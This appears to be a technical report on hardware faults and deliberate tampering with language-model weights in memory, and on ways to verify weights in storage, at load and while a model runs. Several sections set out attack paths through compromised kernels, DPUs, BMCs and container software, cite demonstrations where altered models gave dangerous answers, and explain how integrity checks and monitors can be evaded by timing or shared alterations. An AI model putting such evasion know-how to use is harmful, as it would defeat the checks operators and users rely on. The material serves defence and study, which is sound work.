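Silent software errors are common. *Ekka* (2026) collected 90 reports of them in vLLM and SGLang, two popular programs for serving language models. Engineers can distinguish software errors from hardware faults by checking which machines are affected. A bug or a wrong setting should affect every machine with the same software and configuration, while a hardware fault should stay with one machine even when its software changes.

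### Finding and removing faulty chips

Operators test machines before putting them into service and again later, and watch for suspicious behaviour between tests. Mitra and colleagues give the results for one type of server that Google uses in large numbers. Each row counts only the machines that the methods above it had missed.

| Method | Share of defective machines found | Found per million machines |
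|---|---|---|
| Tests after installation, before any real work | 12% | 479 |
| Tests in idle moments or while the machine is out of service | 29% | 1,099 |
| Crashes and other suspicious events | 49% | 1,886 |
| Checks built into users' own software | 10% | 393 |

Nearly nine out of ten defective machines were already in service when Google found them. One useful clue was a series of crashes concentrated on a single processor core. When Google tested such cores further, more than 70% silently corrupted data, and fewer than 10% were false alarms.

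Meta's methods trade thoroughness for speed. Its Fleetscanner tool runs dedicated tests during maintenance and takes 45 to 60 days to cover the whole fleet. Ripple runs much shorter tests alongside normal work and covers the fleet in days. Hardware Sentinel analyses errors in ordinary programs instead of running tests, and Meta says it outperforms the testing-based methods by 41%.

Standard tests are especially likely to miss faults that remain after a first round of screening. Lei and colleagues ran the manufacturer's diagnostic tests on eight GPU machines known to corrupt data, and the tests identified two. An earlier ByteDance study reported a detection rate of about 70%. Lei and colleagues attribute the difference to the fact that all eight machines had already passed strict tests, which had filtered out the faults that were easier to detect.

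Repeating real work is more effective. Training programs often discard intermediate results to save memory and recalculate them later, and Aegis compares the two versions. It also uses checksums on some calculations. It identified all eight machines while slowing production training by less than 1%. Its detection rate may be lower on other machines, since these had a known history of corruption. In production, Aegis missed one faulty GPU that other methods found.

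This overhead is low largely because training already does some calculations twice. A service that only answers users doesn't, so its operator would have to add the repeated calculations. For serving, Meta describes an alternative that records the normal range of values inside a model and flags values outside it. Because this takes a lot of computation, Meta suggests applying it to a sample of the work.

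Zheng and colleagues built SDCHunter to find the faulty GPU after a training job goes wrong. It divides the cluster into two groups, gives both the same data and looks for the point where their results differ. Training can resume on the healthy machines within about an hour while engineers narrow the search. ByteDance has used it to handle 40 incidents.

Removing bad hardware reduces the problem. Aegis recorded 13 incidents in the first half of its deployment and five in the second. But proving that a particular chip is bad can be hard. Google sends fewer than 10% of its defective chips back for detailed analysis, and in 36% of those cases the manufacturer can't reproduce the fault. At ByteDance, one GPU with a known memory fault passed every test after a restart, then began corrupting data again a month later.

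### Telling a fault from an attack

At the rate Google and Meta report, an operator with 100,000 accelerators would have about 100 chips that silently corrupt data. Deliberate tampering is therefore an unlikely explanation for a model's strange answer, and engineers have good reason to check for other causes first. Zheng and colleagues say that ByteDance's engineers usually suspected software and could spend days or weeks on it before considering the hardware. Engineers might not consider an attack until they had ruled out both.

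Error counters can reveal Rowhammer, but they look normal both when an attacker overwrites a weight with an ordinary instruction and when a multiplier is defective. Comparing the stored weights with a trusted copy would distinguish these two cases. Restarting the machine is a weaker test because it would remove an altered weight but can also make a hardware fault disappear temporarily.

Tools for finding faulty chips also rely on assumptions that an attacker can break. Xia and colleagues run a sensitive calculation twice and compare the results, because a random fault is unlikely to affect both runs identically. If someone has changed a weight in memory, both runs use the changed weight and produce the same wrong answer. Aegis has the same limitation when it repeats a multiplication using the weights already in GPU memory.

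Comparing machines with one another doesn't reveal altered weights if all the machines loaded the same ones. TrainSDC, for example, flags a machine whose values differ from the median of the others, so it would miss an alteration they all share.

Operators can save money by checking chips only part of the time, but this creates another weakness. Mitra and colleagues recommend it because a defective chip keeps making errors, so a later check will eventually catch it. An attacker who can choose when to interfere doesn't have to keep causing errors, so later checks may miss the interference.

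These tools can still catch tampering that affects only one of the two results they compare. Aegis once raised an alarm because a bug in ByteDance's training software had written data outside its allotted memory. A malicious write at the same moment could have caused the same mismatch, and the engineers would have needed other evidence to tell that it was deliberate.

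## Altering a loaded model through firmware and privileged software

The operating system, drivers and attached devices all write to memory as part of their normal operation. An attacker who takes over one of them can change a model's weights with an ordinary write, without finding weak memory cells or defeating ECC. In one of the demonstrations that Eclypsium and NVIDIA made public in October 2026, an altered model advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home.

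### What each layer can reach

An operator can encrypt the weights file on a drive, but the weights must be decrypted before the processor can compute with them. Anthropic writes in a paper on running models confidentially that the computation "requires full access" to the inputs, outputs and weights. Any component that can write to the right part of memory can therefore change a model's behaviour while it is serving users.

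The table shows what the main components can normally write to on a server that doesn't encrypt its memory.

| Component | Job | What it can write to |
|---|---|---|
| Serving program | Runs the model | Its own weights, in host and GPU memory |
| GPU driver | Controls the graphics card | The card's memory, and host memory if the driver runs inside the kernel |
| Kernel | Manages the machine for all other programs | All the host memory assigned to it, and the GPU through its driver |
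| Hypervisor | Divides one machine into several virtual ones | The memory of every virtual machine |
| GPU firmware | Runs the card's internal controllers | The card's memory, and host memory that the IOMMU leaves open |
| Network card or DPU | Moves data in and out of the server | Host memory that the IOMMU leaves open |
| System firmware | Starts the machine | All host memory, and the protective settings that the kernel later relies on |
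| Baseboard management controller (BMC) | Lets administrators manage the server remotely | Other components' firmware and settings, and host memory on some servers |

A data processing unit (DPU) is a network card with its own processor and software. NVIDIA describes its BlueField DPUs as part of every server in an "AI factory", its term for a large AI data centre, and promotes them as a security layer that works separately from the host. But that separation also makes it hard for security software on the host to monitor the DPU.

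NVIDIA says that baseboard management controllers (BMCs) often run outside the usual monitoring systems and depend on firmware from other companies. An intruder who takes over a BMC can keep access to every system the BMC controls, and this access may be impossible to detect. Eclypsium has argued that a backdoor in the BMC firmware of NVIDIA's DGX servers could control all the software on a machine, including language models and the answers they give.

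An intruder rarely needs to go that deep. According to Geller, the easiest target is the host machine, including its operating system, kernel and graphics drivers. These contain a lot of software, and many people and programs have some access to them.

An attacker may not even need control of the kernel, because the serving program can already write to its own weights. In *Hands Off*, Stojaczyk and Tinoco (2026) describe a laboratory attack in which a malicious software module rewrote a model's weights in GPU memory and corrupted its answers. They say that security tools designed for ordinary processors miss this kind of attack. Both authors work for Stealthium, which makes a tool to detect it.

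### What the IOMMU blocks

Devices write directly to host memory because sending every byte through the main processor would slow the machine down. Without an IOMMU, a device can write to any physical address. The kernel can use an IOMMU to give each device its own page tables, similar to those that keep programs apart. The IOMMU then looks up each address in the device's tables and blocks access to any memory the kernel hasn't opened to that device.

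Suppose a network card needs a 64 MB buffer for incoming data, and a model's weights are elsewhere in host memory. An intruder who controls the card can corrupt the buffer, but the IOMMU will block the card from writing to the weights.

The IOMMU protects the kernel from devices only if the operator has turned it on. Some operators turn it on but let trusted devices bypass its checks to gain speed. An intruder who controls the kernel can also change the IOMMU's page tables, so the IOMMU doesn't protect against a compromised kernel.

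An IOMMU has to let a device access some memory for the device to work, and GPUBreach got past the IOMMU through that memory. Weights can be exposed in the same way when they arrive over the network. The network card needs permission to write to the buffer that receives them, so a compromised card could change them there before the server copies them to the GPU.

The IOMMU protects only host memory, so it doesn't control what the GPU's driver or firmware writes to the card's own memory, where the weights are while the model runs. It checks only whether a device may write to an address, so it would allow a permitted device to write a wrong weight.

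### The Eclypsium demonstrations

Eclypsium published its report, *Trusted AI Requires Trusted Infrastructure*, on 29 October 2026. It had shared the research exclusively with CNN, which covered it in *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows* (Lyngaas, 2026).

The researchers used an NVIDIA computing platform. In one demonstration, they remotely altered a model's weights so that it gave a higher probability of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. Kalaycı (2026), in *AI Donanımı Hacklenebilir*, a Turkish account of the CNN story, calls the increase significant but gives no figures, so readers can't judge how alarming it was.

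In the other demonstration, the altered model told a patient with chest pain to stay at home instead of seeking care immediately. If the patient was having a heart attack, the delay could be fatal.

According to a Taiwanese news report, *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安* (何, 2026), Eclypsium says such attacks take less than a minute and users notice nothing. That time is presumably measured from when the attacker controls the necessary hardware. Breaking into a well-run data centre would probably take much longer.

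The claim about users is easy to believe, because someone who asks about chest pain sees one answer and has no unaltered model to compare it with. An operator, however, can test the model by putting the same questions to a fresh copy. Neither Kalaycı nor 何 reports whether the altered models would have passed such a test.

Earlier research suggests that some tests might reveal the change. In *TFL*, models with a few planted falsehoods also became less accurate on unrelated questions. But the attack in *TFL* could change only a handful of bits. An attacker who can write to memory directly can change as many weights as needed, so the side effects might be smaller.

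Kalaycı reports that the attacker must control a DPU or a BMC, and that protective settings must be off. An attacker who controls the DPU can then read and change code and data in the machine's memory. A chatbot's users don't have this access, and a customer who rents a GPU doesn't either, unless another flaw lets them break out of the rented environment.

The demonstrations therefore show what an intruder can do after completing the hardest part of the attack, but not how likely anyone is to get that far. Eclypsium says that the attack isn't unique to NVIDIA's hardware and that the effectiveness of security controls depends on how operators configure and use them.

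### The gap between the file and the running model

Eclypsium argues more broadly that operators verify a model's file but not the copy that answers users. The report calls this an "integrity gap", quoted in International Business Times' *AI Models Could Be Compromised Into Delivering Misinformation, Research Finds* (2026).

As well as the main weights, the gap covers the adapters and system prompts that the report lists. Adapters are small sets of extra weights that customise a model, and system prompts are an operator's standing instructions to it. System prompts are ordinary text, so changing one takes far less expertise than choosing which weights to alter. Verifying every weight would not reveal that someone had rewritten the system prompt in memory.

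Intel also describes a "notable gap in runtime integrity measurement" and suggests filling it with IMA, a Linux feature that records fingerprints of files as the system opens them. IMA would reveal a program altered on the drive since startup, but not a weight that changed in memory after the system had read the file.

Eclypsium's report also raises a possible consequence for models that write software, separate from the two demonstrations. Geller quotes its warning that a subtle change could bias a model toward "weakening certificate validation", the check that a program is connected to the right server. If a programmer accepted such code, the weakness would enter another product and remain there even after the operator restored the model's weights.

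### NVIDIA's reply and the outside experts

According to 何, an NVIDIA spokesperson said that the industry already knew about these hypothetical scenarios and that strong memory-access protections effectively block such attacks. This is consistent with the demonstrations, which required protective settings to be off. Eclypsium and NVIDIA seem to agree that the attack works without the protections and that the protections can stop it if operators use them properly, but they differ over how much reassurance this provides.

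The answer depends on how many AI servers run without those protections, and neither side gives a figure in its published comments. The IOMMU is off by default on many machines, which is some reason for concern, though the largest AI companies may configure their servers more carefully than a small business that installs Ubuntu on a workstation. NVIDIA's reply is more convincing for an attack that starts from a DPU than for one that starts from the kernel, because the kernel controls the IOMMU.

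NVIDIA has also announced a security platform intended to protect against hardware attacks and control AI agents. This is probably the Open Agent Safety Platform, which NVIDIA introduced on 28 September 2026 as a design for continuously monitoring agents from within the hardware. John Loucaides, a senior vice-president at Eclypsium, cautioned that attention to AI models shouldn't distract from the security of the computers that run them.

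Two independent hardware-security experts reviewed the findings at CNN's request and, Kalaycı reports, considered them credible and worth taking seriously. Eclypsium also briefed the US National Security Agency and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The briefings suggest that Eclypsium considered the problem important, but they don't show that either agency agreed.

Eclypsium has a commercial interest in these findings. It sells a platform for verifying GPUs, servers and management controllers, so it benefits when operators worry about hardware. It says that leading AI cloud providers use the platform. It also has a business connection to NVIDIA, whose equipment it tested. In December 2025, Eclypsium (2025) announced that it had joined NVIDIA Inception, a programme that supports start-ups.

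These interests are a reason to treat Eclypsium's broader warnings cautiously, but they don't cast much doubt on the demonstrations. NVIDIA took part in the work and had little reason to exaggerate a weakness in its own platform. In its reply, NVIDIA discussed whether protections would block the attack but did not dispute the results. The basic mechanism is uncontroversial, since a component with permission to write to memory can change whatever is stored there.

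### Recent flaws in management and container software

Researchers have recently found serious software flaws that could give an attacker privileged access to AI servers.

In September 2026, *Lights Out* (todb, 2026) disclosed critical flaws in OpenBMC, open-source firmware for management controllers. Some let an attacker get past the login check, and others let a user gain greater privileges. The flaws affect the part of OpenBMC that handles IPMI, a common standard for remote management. To remove such flaws, administrators have to install corrected firmware on every affected server. In the meantime, keeping management controllers on a separate network limits who can reach them.

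Container software is a more direct concern for companies whose customers share GPUs. NVIDIA's Container Toolkit gives programs in containers access to the GPU. Slides from SoCal Linux Expo (2026) describe critical flaws in the toolkit that allowed attackers to compromise the host. In July 2025, NVIDIA rated the severity of one flaw 9.0 out of 10 and fixed it in a new version.

The slides give the example of a customer who escapes from a container and steals another customer's weights from host memory, which would be a loss of confidentiality. An intruder with full control of the host could also change the weights, so the same flaws threaten integrity.

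In a related case from August 2026, researchers used a high-severity flaw in NemoClaw, NVIDIA's software for running AI agents, to reach Ollama, a program that many people use to run models on their own computers. The attack didn't involve firmware or a container escape. The researchers could then persistently poison a model's behaviour, according to eSecurity Planet's *NVIDIA Patches High-Severity NemoClaw Flaw After Model-Poisoning Demo* (2026). NVIDIA has patched the flaw. The case shows that an attacker may be able to alter a model through the software that manages it, without controlling the whole machine.

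Updates can't fix every weakness. Osborne (2026), in *AI's hidden attack surface*, also mentions counterfeit chips entering the supply chain, and argues that nobody can vouch for a model's integrity without vouching for the chips it runs on. That is true in principle, but the Eclypsium demonstrations depended on control of a DPU or BMC and on weak settings. Operators can check settings and update firmware much more easily than they can verify how a chip was made.

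### Has such an attacker already won?

An attacker who controls the kernel or a management controller can already read customers' conversations, copy the weights, shut the service down or rewrite replies before they reach users. A common objection is therefore that such an attacker has little need to alter the weights, which may seem an unnecessarily complicated way to cause harm.

As the objection suggests, operators should first secure the management controllers, update the container software and configure the IOMMU. These measures would prevent many kinds of attack, including changes to weights. A defence that protected only the weights would leave customers' conversations exposed.

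However, some systems are designed to stay secure even when an attacker controls the host, an approach called *confidential computing*. These designs treat the hypervisor, system administrators and attached devices as untrusted or potentially compromised, according to *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025). NVIDIA offers a version that keeps a model encrypted until attestation shows that the hardware is in an acceptable state.

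This matters when a developer runs its model in another company's data centre, because that company's administrators control the host. NVIDIA says the developer's biggest risk is that the machines' owner will steal the weights. The developer might also worry that the owner, or someone who has broken into the owner's systems, will alter them.

Altering a model also has advantages over cruder methods such as rewriting replies on their way to users, which requires a malicious program that keeps running and that security software may find. A changed weight continues to affect answers after the intruder has left, but only until the model is reloaded. An attacker who wants the effect to last for months therefore needs a way back in. A backdoor in a management controller's firmware could provide one, because it can survive a reinstall of the operating system.

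An altered model may also cause harm only on a chosen subject. Changing a chatbot's answers about Taiwan affects only people who ask about Taiwan, whereas shutting it down affects every user and alerts the operator immediately. Eclypsium's demonstrations support this possibility, but without test scores on other subjects, they don't establish how precisely an attacker can limit the change.

Such a change would be hard to recognise as an attack. Models sometimes give bad medical advice without any tampering, so an operator who received a complaint might assume the model had made an ordinary mistake. Anthropic took weeks to find the causes of its models' degraded answers in 2025, and a fluent but slightly biased forecast would attract less attention than those answers did.

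These advantages would appeal most to an attacker who wants to influence decisions without being noticed. Criminals looking for money could probably make more by stealing data or demanding a ransom. Eclypsium suggests that states such as China, Russia and the United States could use these methods against particular users. Kalaycı mentions a faulty AI-assisted US intelligence report from the spring of 2026 that could have led the US Navy to stop a Chinese ship. Kalaycı doesn't attribute the error to tampering, but it shows why an attacker might want to change the output an intelligence analyst gets from a model.

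If an intruder controls the host, a program running there to check the weights may report that they are correct when they aren't. A reliable check therefore has to run somewhere the intruder doesn't control. NVIDIA promotes the DPU as a place to run security software separately from the host, but a compromised DPU was one of the starting points for Eclypsium's attack.

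## Checking weights in storage, at loading and while the model runs

An operator can check a model's weights in the stored file, while a server loads them, or in memory while the model answers users. Publishers have had a common standard for protecting the stored file since 2025. Checks on the running copy exist mainly in research papers, although simple arithmetic suggests that some would add very little overhead.

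### Hashes, signatures and hash trees

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of bits called a digest, which is always 32 bytes long for the commonly used SHA-256. Changing a single bit of the file gives a completely different digest. Hashes are useful for security because it is very hard to find two files with the same digest, or to construct a file that matches a given digest (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025, *Sentry*). An attacker therefore can't feasibly alter a weights file and keep its digest.

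A user still needs a trustworthy copy of the correct digest, because someone who can replace a file on a download site can probably also replace the digest printed next to it. Digital signatures solve this problem. The publisher signs the digest with a private key, which it keeps secret, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed that digest.

A single digest is inconvenient for a very large file, because checking any part of it means reading the whole file. A hash tree, or Merkle tree, avoids this. Suppose a file has four blocks, A, B, C and D. The publisher hashes each block, then hashes the digests of A and B together, and does the same for C and D. Hashing those two results together gives the root hash, which depends on every bit of the file.

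A machine can check block C without reading A, B or D. It hashes C, combines the result first with D's digest and then with the combined digest of A and B, and compares the outcome with the root hash.

The saving is much greater for a real model. Tinfoil (2026), a company that runs AI models on protected hardware, gives the example of 140 GB of weights split into 4 KB blocks, which gives about 34 million blocks. If the tree combines digests in pairs, checking one block requires 26 other digests, or 832 bytes. The machine can verify that block without reading the rest of the weights, and it has to trust only the 32-byte root hash.

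### OpenSSF model signing

A released model usually consists of several files, including the weights, the settings and the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. If a publisher signed each file separately, someone could combine validly signed files from different versions. A standard from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, prevents this.

*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) explains how a publisher signs a model by listing all its files with a digest for each, then signing the whole list. The signature goes in a separate file, so the method works with any model format and leaves the model unchanged. A user checks the signature on the list, hashes the downloaded files and compares the digests. If any digest differs, the model fails the check.

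Publishers can sign with a long-lived key or use Sigstore, a service that confirms the signer's identity and issues a short-lived certificate. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), guidance from an industry group, the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), warns that anyone who steals a long-lived key can sign malicious files with it. Sigstore also records signatures in a public log, where publishers can look for unauthorized signatures in their name.

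The signing software reached version 1.0 in April 2025, as Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025) announced in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*. Several large companies have adopted the standard or tried it out:

- NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*.
- IBM has released signatures for its Granite models, partly to get feedback from users.
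- Google tested automatic signing on Kaggle, its site for sharing models and data. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype that signs each model with the uploader's identity during the upload.

These examples show that publishers are signing models, but a signature only helps if someone checks it. CoSAI recommends checking immediately after download and ideally again just before loading. Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* introduces software that can automate signature checking in Kubernetes, a popular system for managing services across many machines.

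### What a valid signature doesn't show

A valid signature shows who approved a set of files and that the files haven't changed since. CoSAI says signing doesn't guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness. Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026) point out in *Attesting LLM Pipelines* that integrity checks can't rule out backdoors either. A publisher may unknowingly sign a model with a backdoor planted during training.

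Insiders can also alter a model before anyone signs it. Gan and Ghodsi mention an intern who sabotaged internal models at ByteDance. CoSAI therefore advises publishers to sign a model as soon as training ends and again when they release it, so that a change between the two signings would show up.

*BadEngram* (2026) tests whether a signed list of digests can detect a backdoor in six blocks of a language model's weights. The check accepted the original model, rejected the altered one and identified exactly those six blocks. But according to the paper, it would miss a malicious model signed at the source, a compromised signing system, and any change made after the check.

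The list also has to cover everything that affects the model's behaviour. *ShadowLogic* (2025) describes backdoors in a model's computation graph, the stored description of the model's operations and their order. These backdoors leave the weights unchanged, so hashing only the weights would not detect them.

A file's signature can't reveal changes in memory, which is its most important limitation for a service that runs for weeks. In the laboratory attack by Stojaczyk and Tinoco, the file on the drive stayed intact, so checking its signature before and after the attack would have found nothing wrong.

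### Checking weights as they load

According to *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (Spoczynski and Melara, 2025), hashing a model with SHA-256 on a server's main processor can take several minutes for 100 GB and tens of minutes for models near 1 TB. An operator who needs to start a service quickly may therefore check the file once and reuse the result, even though someone could change the file later. Even if the operator checks the file just before loading it, an attacker could still alter the weights on their way to the GPU.

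Gan and Ghodsi narrowed this gap by hashing the weights after they reach GPU memory. Their system, Sentry, splits the weights into 8 KB blocks, hashes many of them at once and combines the digests in a tree. On an RTX A6000, it was up to 269 times faster than the main processor with the SHA-3 hash function, and up to 30 times faster with SHA-256, which ordinary processors have special instructions for. The largest model they tested, GPT2-XL, has only 1.6 billion weights.

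**Modelwrap**, Tinfoil's system, checks each block as the server reads it from the drive. It works as follows:

1. Tinfoil downloads one exact version of a model from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and compares the files with the site's checksums.
2. It packs the files into a read-only disk image and builds a hash tree over the image. Anyone can repeat this with a public model and should get the same root hash.
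3. It puts the root hash in the start-up settings of a trusted execution environment, a hardware-isolated area meant to protect code and data even from the machine's operator. The hardware includes these settings in a signed report, so customers can check which root hash the server uses.
4. The serving program reads the weights in the usual way. A part of the Linux kernel called dm-verity intercepts each read, hashes the block and follows the tree up to the root hash.
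5. If the result doesn't match, dm-verity returns an error instead of the data, so the altered block never reaches the serving program.

Checking weights with dm-verity protects against someone who controls the server's storage and swaps the data after a signature check. The serving program needs no changes, and the method is well tested, because Android phones have used it to protect their system files since 2013. Customers can also confirm that they are getting the same model every time, even if the weights are secret.

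The hash tree adds about 0.8% to the model's size. Tinfoil took 13 minutes and 25 seconds to prepare Kimi K2, a 554 GB model, but it has to do this only once per version. Loading from a fast drive takes about 80% longer, but Tinfoil expects a newer version of Linux to reduce this slowdown.

Modelwrap uses dm-verity, which checks data only when it is read from the drive. Modelwrap therefore doesn't slow the model down after loading, but it also can't detect a weight that later changes in GPU memory.

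### Hashing the weights in memory

The most direct way to check a running model is to hash its weights again. The weights have a different layout in GPU memory, so the operator can't use the publisher's digest and has to calculate a new reference digest right after a verified load. If malicious software has edited the weights by then, the new digest will match the edited weights, and later checks won't detect the change.

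Reading the weights takes very little time. Suppose a model has 70 GB of weights in an accelerator that can read 3.35 TB per second, the peak speed of NVIDIA's H100. One pass takes

70 GB ÷ 3,350 GB/s ≈ 0.021 seconds, or 21 milliseconds.

If the operator does this once a minute, reading takes up about 0.035% of the accelerator's time.

The hashing itself probably takes longer. Gan and Ghodsi report that a main processor needs up to 26 seconds to hash GPT2-XL. If their largest speed-up applies to that time, Sentry hashed about 6 GB in a tenth of a second. At that speed, hashing 70 GB would take about one second, or nearly 2% of each minute. Spoczynski and Melara claim that hashing takes less than a millisecond per gigabyte, which would reduce that share to about 0.1%. Their figure seems optimistic, because it would require reading more than 1 TB per second, about the full memory speed they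 give for a typical GPU.

Small devices are much slower. *BridgeHammer* (2026) describes a SHA-256 check for image models on a chip whose main processor and GPU share memory. The check took 206 milliseconds for a model with 24.3 MiB of weights. Checking a 70 GB model at that speed would take more than nine minutes. The prototype checked the weights once, before starting the model, and did not start it if the digest was wrong.

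A full hash detects any change to the weights, including one an attacker made with an ordinary write, which ECC would accept. It misses a change that is reversed before the next check. It also can't detect a faulty multiplication, because that leaves the weights unchanged.

A program can spread out the work of checking weights by checking random samples. Suppose it checks a random 1% of the blocks every second. One altered block then has a 1% chance of being found each second, so the average wait is 100 seconds. There is still a 37% chance that the change is undetected after 100 seconds and a 5% chance after five minutes. If an attacker alters ten blocks, the average wait to find the first one falls to about ten seconds.

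Checking all the blocks in a fixed order at the same speed would find any lasting change within 100 seconds, and after 50 seconds on average. Random sampling prevents an attacker from predicting which block comes next and restoring it before it is checked. But a change that lasts only one second still has a 99% chance of going undetected.

Simpler checksums can replace cryptographic hashes. RADAR, for example, stores a short checksum for each small group of weights. *Rotated Robustness* tested RADAR on language models with INT8 weights, in groups of 512, on an NVIDIA H200. RADAR added little time while a model processed a prompt, which already takes a lot of arithmetic. The slowdown was more noticeable while a model generated text one token at a time, and it then varied considerably between models. Simple checksums can miss changes that cancel each other out, so they are better suited to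 detecting stray bit flips than changes made by an attacker who can write any value.

The reference values also take up memory. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a study of models that control robots, calculates that one check byte for every eight bytes of weights would add about 0.9 GB to a 7-billion-weight INT8 model. It suggests protecting only the most sensitive 3% to 5% of the weights. Protecting these weights forced the tested attack to use more flips, but the check would miss any change to the rest.

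### Test prompts with known results

An operator can also check a model by regularly giving it the same input and comparing the results. *LM-Fix* (Tahmasivand, Zahran and colleagues, 2025) runs a fixed test text through the model, generates one token, and compares the numbers from the model's last layer with a stored copy. This is much more sensitive than comparing the model's words, because a small change in the numbers often leaves the chosen word the same.

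The researchers tested ten language models with 1 to 30 billion weights. They ran half a million trials on each model, flipping one random bit per trial. The ranges below show the lowest and highest results among the ten models.

| Length of test text | Single-bit flips detected | Added running time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 8–48% | 0.3–0.7% |
| 10 tokens | 66–97% | 0.5–0.9% |
| 100 tokens | 85–99.7% | 0.7–3.5% |
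| 200 tokens | 91–99.8% | 1.0–7.7% |
| 1,000 tokens | 97–99.9% | 3.5–28.9% |

These overheads are for running the test after every reply of up to 200 tokens, before the user sees it. Running the test every few minutes would add far less overhead, but some users might receive wrong answers before the next test.

Most of the missed flips were in the lowest bits of a weight and barely affected how well the model predicted text. On a Llama model with 3 billion weights, the system also detected every version of two published attacks, which used 5 to 25 flips to weaken the model's refusals. Because the test runs the whole model, it can reveal some faulty calculations as well as altered weights.

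The results are likely to be weaker in some real services. None of the ten models was a mixture of experts. In such a model, a test text reaches only the experts that the router selects, so a changed weight in any other expert would not affect the result. The researchers also didn't test an attacker who knew the test text and looked for changes that left its result unchanged.

Exact comparison requires the same calculation to give the same bits every time. This isn't always true on GPUs, which may add numbers in a different order on each run, changing how the results are rounded. An operator might have to run the test separately from users' requests to avoid false alarms.

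### Checksums on matrix products

Most of a language model's work consists of multiplying inputs by matrices, which are grids of weights. A checksum can test the result without repeating the whole multiplication. Take this matrix W and input x:

W = [[1, 2], [3, 4]] and x = (1, 1).

Multiplying the matrix W, with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), by the input (1, 1) gives two outputs, 1 × 1 + 2 × 1 = 3 and 3 × 1 + 4 × 1 = 7, which add up to 10. The columns of W add up to 4 and 6. An operator who stored these sums in advance can calculate the expected total of the outputs as 4 × 1 + 6 × 1 = 10. If the 4 in the matrix then changes to 5, the second output becomes 8 and the total becomes 11, which doesn't match the expected total.

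The same mismatch would appear if W were correct but a faulty circuit had returned 8. The method can detect both wrong calculations and altered weights, but it detects altered weights only if the column sums were calculated before the change. If the program recalculates them from the altered matrix, they become 4 and 7 and predict 11, so the check misses the error. Some versions instead use sums of the inputs and multiply them by the weights in memory. These versions detect calculation errors but not altered weights, because an altered weight affects both results equally.

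**Limits on values** take less computation than checksums. Each output comes from one row of the matrix, and its size can't exceed the length of the row times the length of the input (the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality). The row (3, 4) has length 5 and the input (1, 1) has length of about 1.41, so the limit is about 7.07. The correct output of 7 is within this limit, so an output of 8 would be detected as an error.

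To save time, a program can use a single limit based on the longest row, but this misses more errors. For example, if the 1 in the first row changed to 4, the first output would rise from 3 to 6, which is still below the limit of 7.07. The checksum would catch this error because the outputs would add up to 13.

In *Revisiting Cauchy-Schwarz Norm Bounds for SDC Detection in LLM Inference*, Altenbernd, Everingham and colleagues (2026) compared the limits with the checksums on four language models with 7 to 8 billion weights. They flipped between 1 and 256 bits in the results of multiplications. On average, the limits caught 99% as many faults as the checksums. The checksums slowed the models by 6–13%, while the limits slowed them by less than 5%, and by almost nothing on the larger models. Neither method raised a false alarm.

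Most of the faults did not change the text. Both methods missed some that did, including flips in low mantissa bits. The researchers changed results rather than weights, so these figures don't show how well either method would detect tampering with the weights.

Limits did much worse on the router of Mixtral, a mixture-of-experts model, where they caught only 55% as many faults as checksums did. A small error in the router can make it select a different expert, and limits tend to miss small errors.

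Rounding prevents checksums from catching every error. BF16 numbers have so few digits that two correct ways of calculating a total usually give slightly different answers, so the program has to tolerate a small difference. Khosla (2026), in *Calibrating the Checksum*, measured these differences in 20,000 correct multiplications and set a tolerance that should give one false alarm per million. With that tolerance, the checksum caught 76% of single flips in exponent bits, short of Khosla's target of 90%, and none of 600 samples with flips in the lowest mantissa bits. The tests used random matrices, so results on a language model could differ.

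Real faults may be even harder to detect. Khosla cites a test by Ma and colleagues in which checksums missed the errors on 14 of their 15 faulty machines, apparently because the errors were no larger than ordinary rounding differences. Integer arithmetic, such as INT8, involves no rounding, so checksums can be exact.

Khosla also found a programming mistake that could hide the worst errors. If a fault makes the result undefined, a simple test of whether the difference exceeds the tolerance returns false, so the program raises no alarm. Correcting this mistake in his own analysis raised the detection rate by up to 14 percentage points in some tests.

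Huang and colleagues argue against putting checksums on every multiplication and protect only selected layers. Memory speed already limits how fast most language models run, and checksums add reads and writes. Engineers would also have to modify many separate GPU programs by hand. *ReaLM* (2025) instead avoids unnecessary recalculation by ignoring errors too small or too rare to affect the model's answers.

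### Redundant copies

An operator can run two copies of a model on the same input and compare the results. A difference shows that something is wrong, but not which copy is right. With three copies, the operator can accept the answer that two of them agree on. This catches both altered weights and faulty calculations, even small ones, if only one copy is affected.

The main drawback is that a second copy of the model doubles the computation and takes up as much accelerator memory as the first, which is another 70 GB for a 70 GB model. Tahmasivand and colleagues consider full duplication impractical for large language models.

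Large operators already run many copies of a model to handle demand, so they could compare digests of the weights across machines with little extra work. If the copies use the same layout, this would reveal a change on one machine, but not a change that all the machines had loaded.

*LM-Fix* repairs weights with less redundancy, storing extra data equal to 1.9–5% of the model's memory. This is enough to find and restore up to 50 damaged weights per layer. The repair was more than 100 times faster than reloading the model. It would be most useful for a device that would otherwise have to download its weights again over a slow connection after a fault.

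### Why checking the weights is not enough

A model can give wrong answers even when every weight is correct. *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (Yamamoto and Matsuura, 2026) studies bit flips in the KV cache, where a model stores intermediate results for reuse.

Many requests to a chatbot begin with the same text, such as the operator's standing instructions. By default, the serving program vLLM processes this text once, stores the results in blocks of 16 tokens and reuses them for every request that starts the same way. It keeps only one copy of each block in GPU memory and doesn't check whether that copy has changed.

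The researchers used software to flip single bits in these shared blocks while running Qwen3-8B with BF16 values. They tested all 16 bit positions across 2,400 trials. For 13 of the positions, the model almost always kept writing fluent text, but some of it changed. In one reply, "Hydrogen" or "Helium" became "Hydrogen" or "Oxygen". Flipping the top exponent bit usually produced obvious nonsense.

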